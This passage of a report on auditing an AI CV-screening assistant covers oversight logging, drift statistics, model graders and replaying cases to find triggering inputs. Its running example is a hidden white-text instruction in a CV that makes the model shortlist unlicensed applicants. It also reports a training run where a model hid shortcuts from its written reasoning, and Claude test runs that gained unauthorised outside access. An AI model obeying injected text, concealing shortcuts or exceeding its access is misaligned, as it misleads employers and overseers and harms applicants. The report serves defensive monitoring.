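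- authority transitions: the assistant refers an application, and from then on a recruiter decides
- declared and observed role: the employer calls the score advice, but recruiters accept all 400 shortlisted applicants unread
- oversight checkpoints: a recruiter must open the CV before confirming a result
- repair episodes: a recruiter notices the missing licence and corrects the group
- grounding signals: the recruiter looked at the part of the CV that the score relied on
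- final decision ownership: a particular manager is responsible for the rejection

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt compensation.

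A log of inputs and outputs would contain the question and the wrong answer, but not whether Air Canada meant the chatbot to state policy or only to direct people to the right page, whether any employee was assigned to check its answers, or who took over when Moffatt complained. The paper describes gaps of this kind. However, the tribunal reached its decision without such records. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The extra records would have been more useful for preventing further wrong answers than for deciding liability.

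The paper claims that ordinary logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI systems make high-risk decisions together. Article 12 offers little support for this claim, since it does not mention delegation or ownership of decisions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) bases a similar argument on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A company will struggle to prove that oversight was possible if its records don't show whether a person was able to intervene. This argument is more convincing, and it fits the observation in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that keeping a log and enabling oversight are separate duties.

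The proposal is sound practical advice. A recruiter's approval has little value if it came after the rejection email went out, and only a log with both times would show that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined agents that write code, operate business software through a browser and handle customer service. It found that their records included checkpoints without timing and validators with no visible sign of independence.

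The meaning of a reply can also be unclear. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a method for labelling agents' records, gives several kinds of customer reply the same label because it's often impossible to tell from the records whether the customer was making a choice or giving permission to act. If an agent asks a recruiter, "Move these twelve to reject?" and the recruiter types "ok", the log should include the question and the list that was on the screen.

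### How closely to record staff

Several of these records are about employees. Suppose five recruiters share the 1,000 referred applications equally. At two minutes per application, each recruiter's 200 would take nearly seven hours. If the log shows that one recruiter finished in 40 minutes, or 12 seconds per application, the employer has good reason to doubt that anyone read the CVs. The log also gives the employer a detailed record of that recruiter's working day, which a manager could use in a dispute over pay or dismissal.

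Such records may prove less than they seem to. Solozobov acknowledges that a trace cannot show whether an override was substantive or ceremonial. The same applies to approvals, because people tend to trust automated advice. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit in a simulated fire, although the robot had already malfunctioned. A log of that experiment would have recorded full agreement with the robot. Review time is a little more informative, but recruiters who know their employer measures it can leave a CV open without reading it.

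*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose logs identify the customer organisation but not the individual who oversaw a result. To record that individual, the company would have to redesign its login and logging systems, and doing so might conflict with privacy. The study treats the omission as a gap under Article 12(3) of the EU AI Act, but that paragraph covers only remote biometric identification, so the Act does not require the same of CV screening.

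Some identification is still worthwhile, because without it the employer could not trace the stolen account that moved twelve friends to the shortlist. A pseudonym, such as "recruiter 07", is a reasonable compromise if only a few people hold the key and may use it only for an investigation. For security-critical actions, the verification standard from the security organisation OWASP goes further and calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome, according to *Agentic process evidence*.

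For ordinary applications, the employer can record the decision, the reason for any change, and whether the recruiter saw the score first. It can leave out mouse movements and individual timings, and report review times only for the whole team. To find out whether recruiters exercise their own judgement, it can compare their decisions with those of colleagues who review the same CVs without the scores. This intrudes less than timing everyone.

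### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is tempting to use as evidence because it reads like an account of why the model gave a score. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' conversations, cites a growing need to understand agents' chains of thought after the event. By contrast, Faramesh, a system that authorises agents' actions, deliberately leaves reasoning out of its records to keep them deterministic, according to Solozobov. As a result, its records can't establish whether the agent's intention was correct.

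Logging the model's reasoning can help because the text sometimes points to the trigger. If the reasoning for application 48817 included "the CV asks for a top score", an investigator would know to look in the CV. Even a false statement can help, because if the model wrote that the applicant held the licence, the investigator could search the input for whatever had suggested it.

But the reasoning is also an output of the model, and it can omit what the model did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought that the model was behaving better.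 Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result comes from one training run with an unusual mistake, so an employer can't assume that its own model hides things at the same rate. Still, the starting figure was well above zero. The employer also can't know whether its supplier's training put similar pressure on the model's reasoning, deliberately or by accident.

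A mention of the white sentence in the model's reasoning is therefore a good lead to test, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that the sentence had no effect. Similarly, the model may mark down career breaks even if its reasoning never refers to them, and the matched pairs of CVs are a much better test of whether it does.

The employer should log the model's reasoning where the supplier provides it, in a separate field labelled as model output. Some suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning, and the label should identify it as one. The text needs the same protection as the CV, because it may contain guesses about an applicant's health or family that appear nowhere else. When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer should not present the logged reasoning as the cause of the decision.

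## Detecting deviations in the log

A recruiter noticed the problem with application 48817 by reading the CV, but nobody can read 2,000 applications a day that carefully. The employer therefore needs software that compares logged outputs with expected behaviour and raises an alarm when they differ. The table lists the main methods, from the simplest to the most demanding.

| Method | What it compares | Logged fields it needs |
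|---|---|---|
| Rule check | One output with a written rule | Score and group, plus any facts in the rule |
| Rate | The share of one outcome with its usual share | Time, group, job, and any subgroup of interest |
| Distribution | Today's scores with those of the reference period | Time and exact score |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | Small departures, added up over days | The same as for a rate, with no missing days |
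| Fixed test inputs | Today's answers with earlier answers to the same inputs | Full output, model returned, settings, and a mark that identifies tests |
| Model grader | One output with another model's opinion of it | CV text, finished system prompt, retrieved documents, full output, and the grader's own version and prompt |

### Rule checks on single outputs

A rule check gives a result for every application and needs no statistics. Besides the licence rule, the employer could check that each score lies between 0 and 100, that everyone with 75 or more is on the shortlist, and that the model used is the one the software requested. It could also flag any CV that yields fewer than 500 characters of text, such as a scanned page.

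Rules also produce false alarms. If 300 licensed nurses apply each day and the licence rule fails to recognise 2% of genuine numbers because of stray spaces, the rule will wrongly flag six nurses a day. This is easy to fix because the log records which rule failed on which CV, and an engineer who reads the six entries will soon see the spaces. Statistical alarms are harder to act on because they show only that something about a large group has changed.

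### Comparing rates

Suppose the assistant rejects 34% of applicants one day instead of the usual 30%, or 680 people instead of 600. No single rejection breaks a rule. To judge whether chance could explain the rise, the employer divides it by the standard error:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p is the day's rejection rate, p₀ is the reference rate and n is the number of applications. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/2,000), or 1.02 percentage points, so the rise is 3.9 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a rise that large would occur on about one day in 20,000.

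The same four-point rise is much harder to see in a small group. If 100 applicants a day have a career break, the standard error of their daily rejection rate is 4.6 points, which is larger than the rise. The employer needs about 1,180 such applicants, or 12 days of applications, before the rise amounts to 3 standard errors. By then the assistant will have rejected about 48 people whom it would previously have kept. The employer can only run this check if the log identifies applicants with a career break, or keeps enough of each CV for software to identify them later.

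The formula treats applications as independent, but they seldom are. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a deployed model's interactions form a dependent sequence, because prompts, retrieved documents and users' behaviour all change over time. One badly worded vacancy might attract a hundred unsuitable applicants in an afternoon and raise the rejection rate even though the assistant is working properly. The employer should therefore check how much the daily rejection rate actually varied during the reference period. If its standard deviation was 2 points, a four-point rise would occur by chance about once every six weeks and would hardly justify an alarm.

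### Comparing distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares all the scores at once. For every possible score x, the software calculates F(x), the share of applicants who scored x or less, for today and for the reference period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_today(x) − F_reference(x)|

The test needs ordered data, preferably on a continuous scale, according to StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*. It therefore suits scores out of 100 better than the three groups.

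With 2,000 applications and a two-month reference period, a gap of 4.1 points is about as unusual as a rate that differs by 3 standard errors. If 4% of applicants drop below the rejection line and nothing else changes, the gap is 4 points, so the test narrowly misses a change that the simple rate comparison detects easily. The test does better when scores change but the rates don't. For example, if an update moves 10% of applicants from the fifties to the sixties, they all still go to a recruiter, so the three groups keep their sizes, but the gap is 10 points. That change could matter a good deal if recruiters start with the highest scores and run out of time.

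Another common measure, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. It adds up the changes in each group's share:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a group's actual share today and eᵢ is its expected share. If the shares for reject, refer and shortlist move from 30/50/20 to 34/49/17, the three terms are 0.0050, 0.0002 and 0.0049, and the index is about 0.01. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. The index would not get close to 0.1 until the split reached about 40/50/10, when the assistant would be rejecting 200 more people a day and shortlisting half as many as before.

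*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) criticises these thresholds mainly for ignoring the sample size and the number of groups. Statisticians have shown that a rescaled index follows a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed. With a large reference period, the rescaling amounts to multiplying the index by the number of new cases. Here that gives about 20, far above the 5% critical value of 6.0 for three groups, so the change is clearly not due to chance. The rule of thumb can also produce false alarms. With 100 applications a day and ten score bands, the index would exceed 0.1 on about one day in three even if nothing had changed.

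Żatuchin recommends both tests for comparing answers from different periods, even if the model version is fixed.

### Adding up small departures

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total, so that small departures in the same direction accumulate. Each day the software expresses the rejection rate as y, the number of standard errors above the reference rate, and updates the total:

C = max(0, C_previous + y − k)

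The allowance k is usually half the shift the employer wants to detect quickly, and it keeps the total, C, close to zero while the rate is steady. An alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit, h. A second total works the same way for falls in the rate.

With the common settings of k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster than a daily 3-standard-error alarm and large shifts slightly more slowly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics book, reports that the daily alarm takes an average of 44 days to detect a shift of one standard error, while the CUSUM takes about 10. For a shift of three standard errors, the averages are 2.0 days for the daily alarm and 2.6 for the CUSUM.

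For the 100 applicants a day with a career break, a four-point rise is 0.87 standard errors. The CUSUM total then grows by about 0.37 a day and passes the limit after 13 days on average. This is a day longer than the 12 days calculated earlier, but that calculation assumed that someone began counting on the day the change occurred, and the CUSUM works without that date.

The chapter also describes restarting the total at half the limit instead of zero. This cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard error from 10.4 days to 6.4, while making false alarms only slightly more frequent. A sensible time to do this is the morning after the supplier installs a new model version, when the scores are more likely to change than on an ordinary day.

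### Fifty measures and 49 false alarms

The employer will probably want to watch more than one rate. Five measures for each of ten jobs make 50 measures. Even if nothing is wrong, each has a 0.27% chance of landing more than 3 standard errors from its reference value on a given day, so the employer can expect about 49 false alarms a year (50 × 365 × 0.0027). Many of the measures will be correlated because they describe the same applicants. This doesn't change the expected yearly total, but the false alarms will tend to come in bunches, which makes them look more convincing than they are.

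The table compares several ways to reduce these alarms. The large change is the rise from 30% to 34% among all 2,000 applicants, and the small change is the same rise among 100 applicants a day. The calculations assume that days are independent and that rates are normally distributed with a constant spread.

| Alarm rule for each of 50 measures | False alarms a year | Average delay, large change | Average delay, small change |
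|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 3 standard errors on one day | 49 | 1.2 days | 60 days |
| Beyond 4 standard errors on one day | 1 | 2.2 days | 3 years |
| Beyond 2 standard errors, same direction, two days running | 18 | 2.1 days | 67 days |
| Beyond 3 standard errors over a whole week | 7 | 7 days | 29 days |
| CUSUM with a limit of 5 | 39 | 2 days | 13 days |
| CUSUM with a limit of 8 | 2 | 2.9 days | 21 days |

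A threshold of 4 standard errors is close to the one given by the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. This threshold works well for large changes but makes small ones nearly undetectable. The CUSUM with the higher limit is the best compromise in the table, since it removes nearly all the false alarms and takes only about eight days longer to detect the small change. Combined with a daily alarm at 4 standard errors for sudden failures, it would produce about three false alarms a year.

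The employer could also watch ten measures instead of 50. This would cut false alarms by four fifths without any delay, but the other 40 would go unwatched.

False alarms cost money and distract staff. Xie lists several responses to an alarm, including human review and suspending a feature. For the screening assistant, a cautious response would be to stop automatic rejections and send all 600 a day to recruiters. At two minutes each, that adds 20 hours of work a day. An employer that expects 49 false alarms a year can't afford to respond like this, and its staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

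### Tests that allow constant checking

A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once. People who monitor AI systems often run it again after every new result, which raises that chance. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on streams of graded answers in which nothing changed. A rolling test at the 5% level gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

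Recent work replaces repeated tests with a kind of bet. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a version for text and images. Before each new item arrives, the software guesses how the data may have changed and chooses a measure, f, that should be higher if the guess is right. It then calculates the return, r, which is the value of f for the new item minus its average over a calibration set of normal items. The accumulated evidence, M, grows or shrinks accordingly:

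M = (1 + M_previous) × (1 + λr)

The stake, λ, must be small enough that one bad guess can't lose everything. If nothing has changed, the returns average zero, so no strategy makes a profit on average. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, and the average wait for a false alarm is then at least 1/α items. If the employer ran 50 monitors on daily figures and set 1/α at 18,250 days, it could expect about one false alarm a year in total.

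Unlike CUSUM, the software can change its guess as it goes. This helps because a narrow measure fixed in advance may miss an unexpected change, while a broad one detects everything slowly. Zhou and colleagues found that adaptive monitors were faster than fixed ones at the same rate of false alarms in tests on three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes. In some versions, a language model proposed the measures in plain words. For CVs, it might propose "claims to meet every requirement", which would be informative if many applicants began to copy the same hidden sentence.

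The guarantee is approximate because it relies on the calibration set to represent normal data. It becomes exact only as the set grows, though 30 items were enough in the experiments. It also assumes that the items are independent, so Xie's warning about dependent applications is relevant here too.

### Fixed test inputs on a schedule

Apart from some of the rules, all the methods so far measure the assistant and the applicants together. Fixed test inputs keep the applicants constant. Suppose the employer runs the same 100 stored CVs every night and compares the average score with that of ten earlier runs. If scores for the same CV vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.3 points, and a general shift of one point is visible the next morning. The nightly run adds only 5% to the assistant's daily work.

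However, an overall average would hide a change that affects few CVs. If ten of the 100 CVs contain a career break, a four-point penalty lowers the average by 0.4 points. The employer should therefore look at the matched pairs separately. It also has to mark each test run in the log, or the nightly CVs will distort the rates for real applicants.

### Watching the supplier's model

An even cheaper test is to send the supplier's model a trivial request and check whether the reply changes. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely first tokens in the reply. These values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of a change.

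To allow for the fluctuation, the software averaged each token's log probability over 24 hourly replies, did the same for the next 24, and calculated the average difference across all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

It reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule excluded small shifts.

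The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 services at seven providers, or 0.86 per service per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per service per year, while OpenAI's 19 services had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A provider can still change the version of such a model it runs or the software around it, even though customers might expect these models to be the most stable.

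Nobody outside the providers knew when the services had really changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many real changes they missed. The 12 standard deviations don't determine either number, because each window shares 23 of its 24 replies with the window an hour earlier, so successive values of S are far from independent.

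The main evidence that the method works comes from a laboratory test in which researchers altered five small open models in 58 ways each and measured how well three methods distinguished the altered models from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, log probabilities scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the comparison of replies.

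Many customers can't use the method, because only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable reply. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences determine which token the model returns, so the reply varies between requests. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the reply then settles on one token.

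To find border inputs, the software sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. It samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then three more times at every check. The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 services. In the laboratory, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 and $67 for the best rival that also used only reply text.

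Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matches a public notice that the provider Together AI was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a larger model. This is better confirmation than the earlier study had, but it covers only one of the eight changes. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per service per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two studies covered different services and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common.

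Both methods could miss a fault that affects only some requests. The border-input study mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet weeks passed before anyone detected them. A fault of that size would affect two or three of the 15 replies that the method collects from a service each day, probably too few to trigger an alarm.

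A suspected change at the supplier is a good reason to run the 100 test CVs immediately instead of waiting until night, though it doesn't show that any CV score has changed. The employer should log the time and results of these checks, which may later help it find the cause of a shift.

### Using another model as a grader

Another language model can read each CV and its score and judge whether the score looks sound. This grader needs the same input the assistant received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three graders with and without the source document behind an answer. Their F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a grader finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was about 0.2 without the document and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. A grader is therefore likely to detect bad scores less reliably if the log keeps the score but drops the CV text.

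Graders differ in their measured error rates and in whether they more often miss bad outputs or flag acceptable ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It missed only about 3% of the wrong answers but marked 15% of the right ones as wrong. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a grader looked for diagnoses in generated text. It missed none in the sample that a person checked, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three of four graders missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For one of the three, Fanar, the ratio was about twenty to one, partly because its safety filter stopped it from judging many of the bad answers.

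Even a single project can produce conflicting figures. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a grader of computer code on 292 cases that people had labelled. The grader accepted no bad solutions but rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. On a separate sample of 20 cases, a variant of the grader accepted two of the four bad solutions. Four bad solutions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the two errors show that the record of accepting none did not extend to this variant and sample.

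For the employer, the main difficulty is that bad scores are rare. Suppose the assistant gives 2,000 scores a day and 1% of them are seriously wrong. If the grader flags 90% of the wrong scores and 5% of the sound ones, it will flag 18 wrong scores and 99 sound ones each day. Recruiters who check the flags will find a real fault in about one of every six or seven, which may still be worthwhile. But anyone who takes the flag rate of 5.9% as the assistant's error rate will overestimate it nearly sixfold.

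Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such figures with an old formula from medical testing. Applied to faults, it is:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. With the figures above, the result is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 1%. Both shares must come from cases that people have also judged. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 such cases.

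An interval that wide would be useless for a fault rate of 1%. At low rates, the correction is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the employer used a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, the formula would give a negative number of faults. A grader can therefore help to find individual bad scores even when it is not nearly accurate enough to measure how many there are.

The employer also can't safely reuse a grader's error rates from another setting. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect grader, and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. The same grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison of two models, a correction based on shared error rates ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The employer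 should therefore measure the grader's errors again after the assistant's supplier changes the language model.

Sending recruiters only the verdicts the grader is unsure about is of limited help, because a grader can be confident and wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models judging the relevance of search results averaged over 95% confidence both when they were right and when they were wrong. Using several graders is also of limited help, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models gave the same wrong verdict as another grader 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The injected CV could cause such a shared error, because every grader that reads it also reads the white sentence and may obey it.

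Graders can change too. If an update lowers a grader's specificity from 95% to 93%, the number of flags rises by about 40 a day and the assistant appears to have got worse. To detect this, Li has the grader re-mark a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Changes in the assistant cannot affect those items, so a shift in their marks must come from the grader. With 200 items and one re-marked after every five new outputs, Li's method detected a real change of grader version in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items, re-marked a quarter as often, it detected 4 of 60 on each. In a harder test with too few re-marked items, the system alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed most changes in the grader to the product.

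Combining a few human labels with a model's grades can also make monitoring faster. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a method that did this raised the alarm about 220 steps after errors passed the permitted level, compared with about 250 for human labels alone. The gain is fairly modest, and the employer would still have to pay people to judge a sample of CVs.

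### Deviations that the methods miss

Rare but severe outputs hardly affect a rate. The assistant scores 2,000 applications a day, so if one score in 10,000 is disastrous, it produces one every five days on average, and no test on daily totals will show it. Random review will probably miss it too, because a recruiter who reads 50 of the day's applications has only a 2.5% chance of seeing it. Even if reviewers read 2,000 randomly chosen applications and find nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or three a day. A rule check on every output is a much better defence against faults that somebody can foresee. The employer depends largely on corrections by recruiters and complaints from applicants to find the rest.

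Any method that looks for change will also miss errors already present in the reference period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested carefully calibrated detectors on long conversations in which the models' performance began to decline at the first turn. In one experiment, the best detector found 6.7% of the changes that the researchers introduced later. In another, most versions of the main measure could not meet the target for false alarms, because the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour were also deteriorating.

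A change in the applicants can also look like a change in the model. Suppose the assistant has always rejected 50% of new graduates and 30% of everyone else, and graduates rarely apply. After a university careers fair, 400 of the day's 2,000 applicants are graduates. The overall rejection rate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30%, or 34%, the same figure that earlier suggested a fault. A change in the applicants can also hide a change in the model. If unusually strong applicants arrive in the week that an update makes the assistant harsher, the overall rate can stay at 30%. In both cases, the rejection rates within each group and the scores of the fixed test CVs help to distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in the model.

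## Finding the input that triggered a deviation

An alarm or a recruiter's correction shows that something went wrong, but not why. An investigator can look for the triggering input in five steps:

1. Preserve the inputs, outputs and configuration before anyone changes them.
2. Search the log for similar deviations and group them.
3. Compare each group with normal cases that share most of the same fields.
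4. Replay the case unchanged to see how often the deviation recurs.
5. Alter one element at a time and replay again.

Searching and comparing identify candidate inputs, and replaying those inputs tests whether they triggered the deviation. All three methods depend on the log being complete and accurate, which has to be checked separately.

### Preserving the state

Investigators of computer crime first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this rule to AI systems and ranks nine kinds of evidence. The contents of the processor's memory may vanish within a single request. The text assembled for the model usually disappears when the request ends unless the system logs it. Server logs, document indexes and agents' memories last longer, though the indexes and memories keep changing. The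 model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data are the most stable, but usually only the developer has them.

The log already holds the CV text and the finished prompt for application 48817, so on 11 March the investigator should first copy the document index and the current settings, which someone could change that afternoon. Any replays should run on a separate copy of the system, partly because the AI Act restricts changes to a live system after a serious incident.

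### Grouping and comparing cases

Suppose the employer searches a week of log entries for nursing applicants who failed the licence rule but still reached the shortlist, and finds 13. Nine of the CVs contain the same sentence in white text. The other four contain nothing unusual except a stray space in the licence number, which the rule can't process. Those four applicants were shortlisted correctly, so an investigator who treated all 13 as one problem would look for a common cause that doesn't exist.

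The investigator then compares the nine with 90 applicants for the same post who also had no licence but were not shortlisted. The same model version scored both groups with the same prompt and scoring guide, so none of those fields can explain on its own why the nine did better. None of the 90 CVs contains the white sentence.

This makes the sentence a likely cause, but an input can accompany a deviation without causing it. All nine applicants also pasted the advertisement's requirements into a skills section, perhaps because the same website recommends both tricks. The pasted list could have raised the scores while the white sentence had no effect. More entries of the same kind would not show which one raised the scores, because the two always appear together.

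A search can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for test runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The employer could likewise run a quick text search over the whole log, then read the matches more closely.

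### Replaying the CV

The investigator reruns application 48817 with the stored CV text, the finished prompt, the retrieved passage and model version 4.2. Each replay needs a new seed, because 20 replays with the same seed could provide little more information than one. The investigator should also alternate between the versions of the CV, so that a busy hour on the server affects them all equally. A replay counts as a recurrence if the CV scores 75 or more and reaches the shortlist.

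| Version of the CV | Shortlisted in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| White sentence removed | 1 |
| White sentence replaced with a harmless one of the same length | 1 |
| White sentence kept, pasted requirements removed | 17 |

If the white sentence made no difference, a gap as wide as 18 against 1 would arise by chance less than one time in ten million. The replacement sentence rules out the possibility that any change to the text would have had this effect. The pasted requirements matter little, although they appeared with the deviation as consistently as the white sentence did. The white sentence is a triggering input because the deviation is much rarer without it.

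With only 20 replays of each version, the shortlisting rates are rough estimates. The true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99% for the original CV, and from nearly zero to 25% without the sentence. The sentence very probably caused the score on 10 March, but the replays don't prove it, because this CV occasionally reaches the shortlist without the sentence.

The replays also don't show that the sentence would work in other CVs, how the model came to follow the instruction, or whether the applicant knew what the sentence would do. The investigator could test the first by adding the sentence to 20 ordinary CVs. Its effect may also depend on other conditions. If the employer rewrote the system prompt to mark off the CV as untrusted material, the sentence might have no effect, so the employer could reasonably treat the prompt as the thing to fix.

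Altering one element at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough to trigger the deviation. If the applicant had hidden the sentence twice, removing either copy might change nothing. The investigator can guard against this by removing larger parts of the CV first and then narrowing the search. If one sentence out of 64 is responsible, halving the suspect text each round finds it in six rounds, or 120 replays at 20 a round. Testing all 64 separately would take 1,280 replays and, at the usual 5% significance level, produce about three false leads. The investigator should retest any sentence found by a long search with a fresh set of replays.

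### When replay fails

The model version that produced the deviation may no longer be available. If the supplier has withdrawn version 4.2, the investigator can replay the CV on 4.3, but the result shows only how 4.3 behaves. Instructions that the customer cannot see may also have changed. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates modified the system prompts of the chatbot Grok on X. A user who replayed a strange answer after the company had restored the prompt would probably have got a normal one.

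Tools and data also change. A search of the nursing register that found no licence on 10 March might find one in April, so the replay should use the stored search result. Some tools are unsafe to run again. If the agent emails applicants, 20 replays could send 20 rejections, so the investigator has to replace the email tool with a simulation.

Numerical results vary between replays even when every version and setting matches. Mahale therefore considers a replay valid only on one fixed combination of processor and software framework, and recommends measuring how much unchanged replays differ and reporting only effects at least that large.

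If unchanged replays never reproduce the deviation, the result is hard to interpret. The deviation may be rare, because its true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 attempts with no recurrence. The investigator may also have restored the wrong state, or the cause may be something the log entry doesn't record.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

In 2025, Claude gave some poor replies because of the server that handled the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in August and September. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how traffic was distributed made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

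About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

The other two faults affected how the software chose tokens. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for the processor, and could discard the most probable token. The effects of the compiler fault changed with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so the prompt's wording could not fully explain the failure.

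Diagnosis was slow partly because the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports seem contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, because they had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

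Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine some of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. The company plans to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

Replaying requests would have been a poor way for a customer to find the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and each was routed independently, 20 replays would have had an 85% chance of missing the faulty servers. With a log of which server handled each request, investigators could have compared good and bad replies directly. Providers can record that information, but customers rarely receive it.

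Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix to its own platform and Google Cloud's by 16 September. It could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible for its users, although it left the cause unresolved for that model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

An agent may make a mistake after hours of work, and rerunning it from the beginning would probably not reproduce the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dealt with this by restarting an agent from just before its most serious action.

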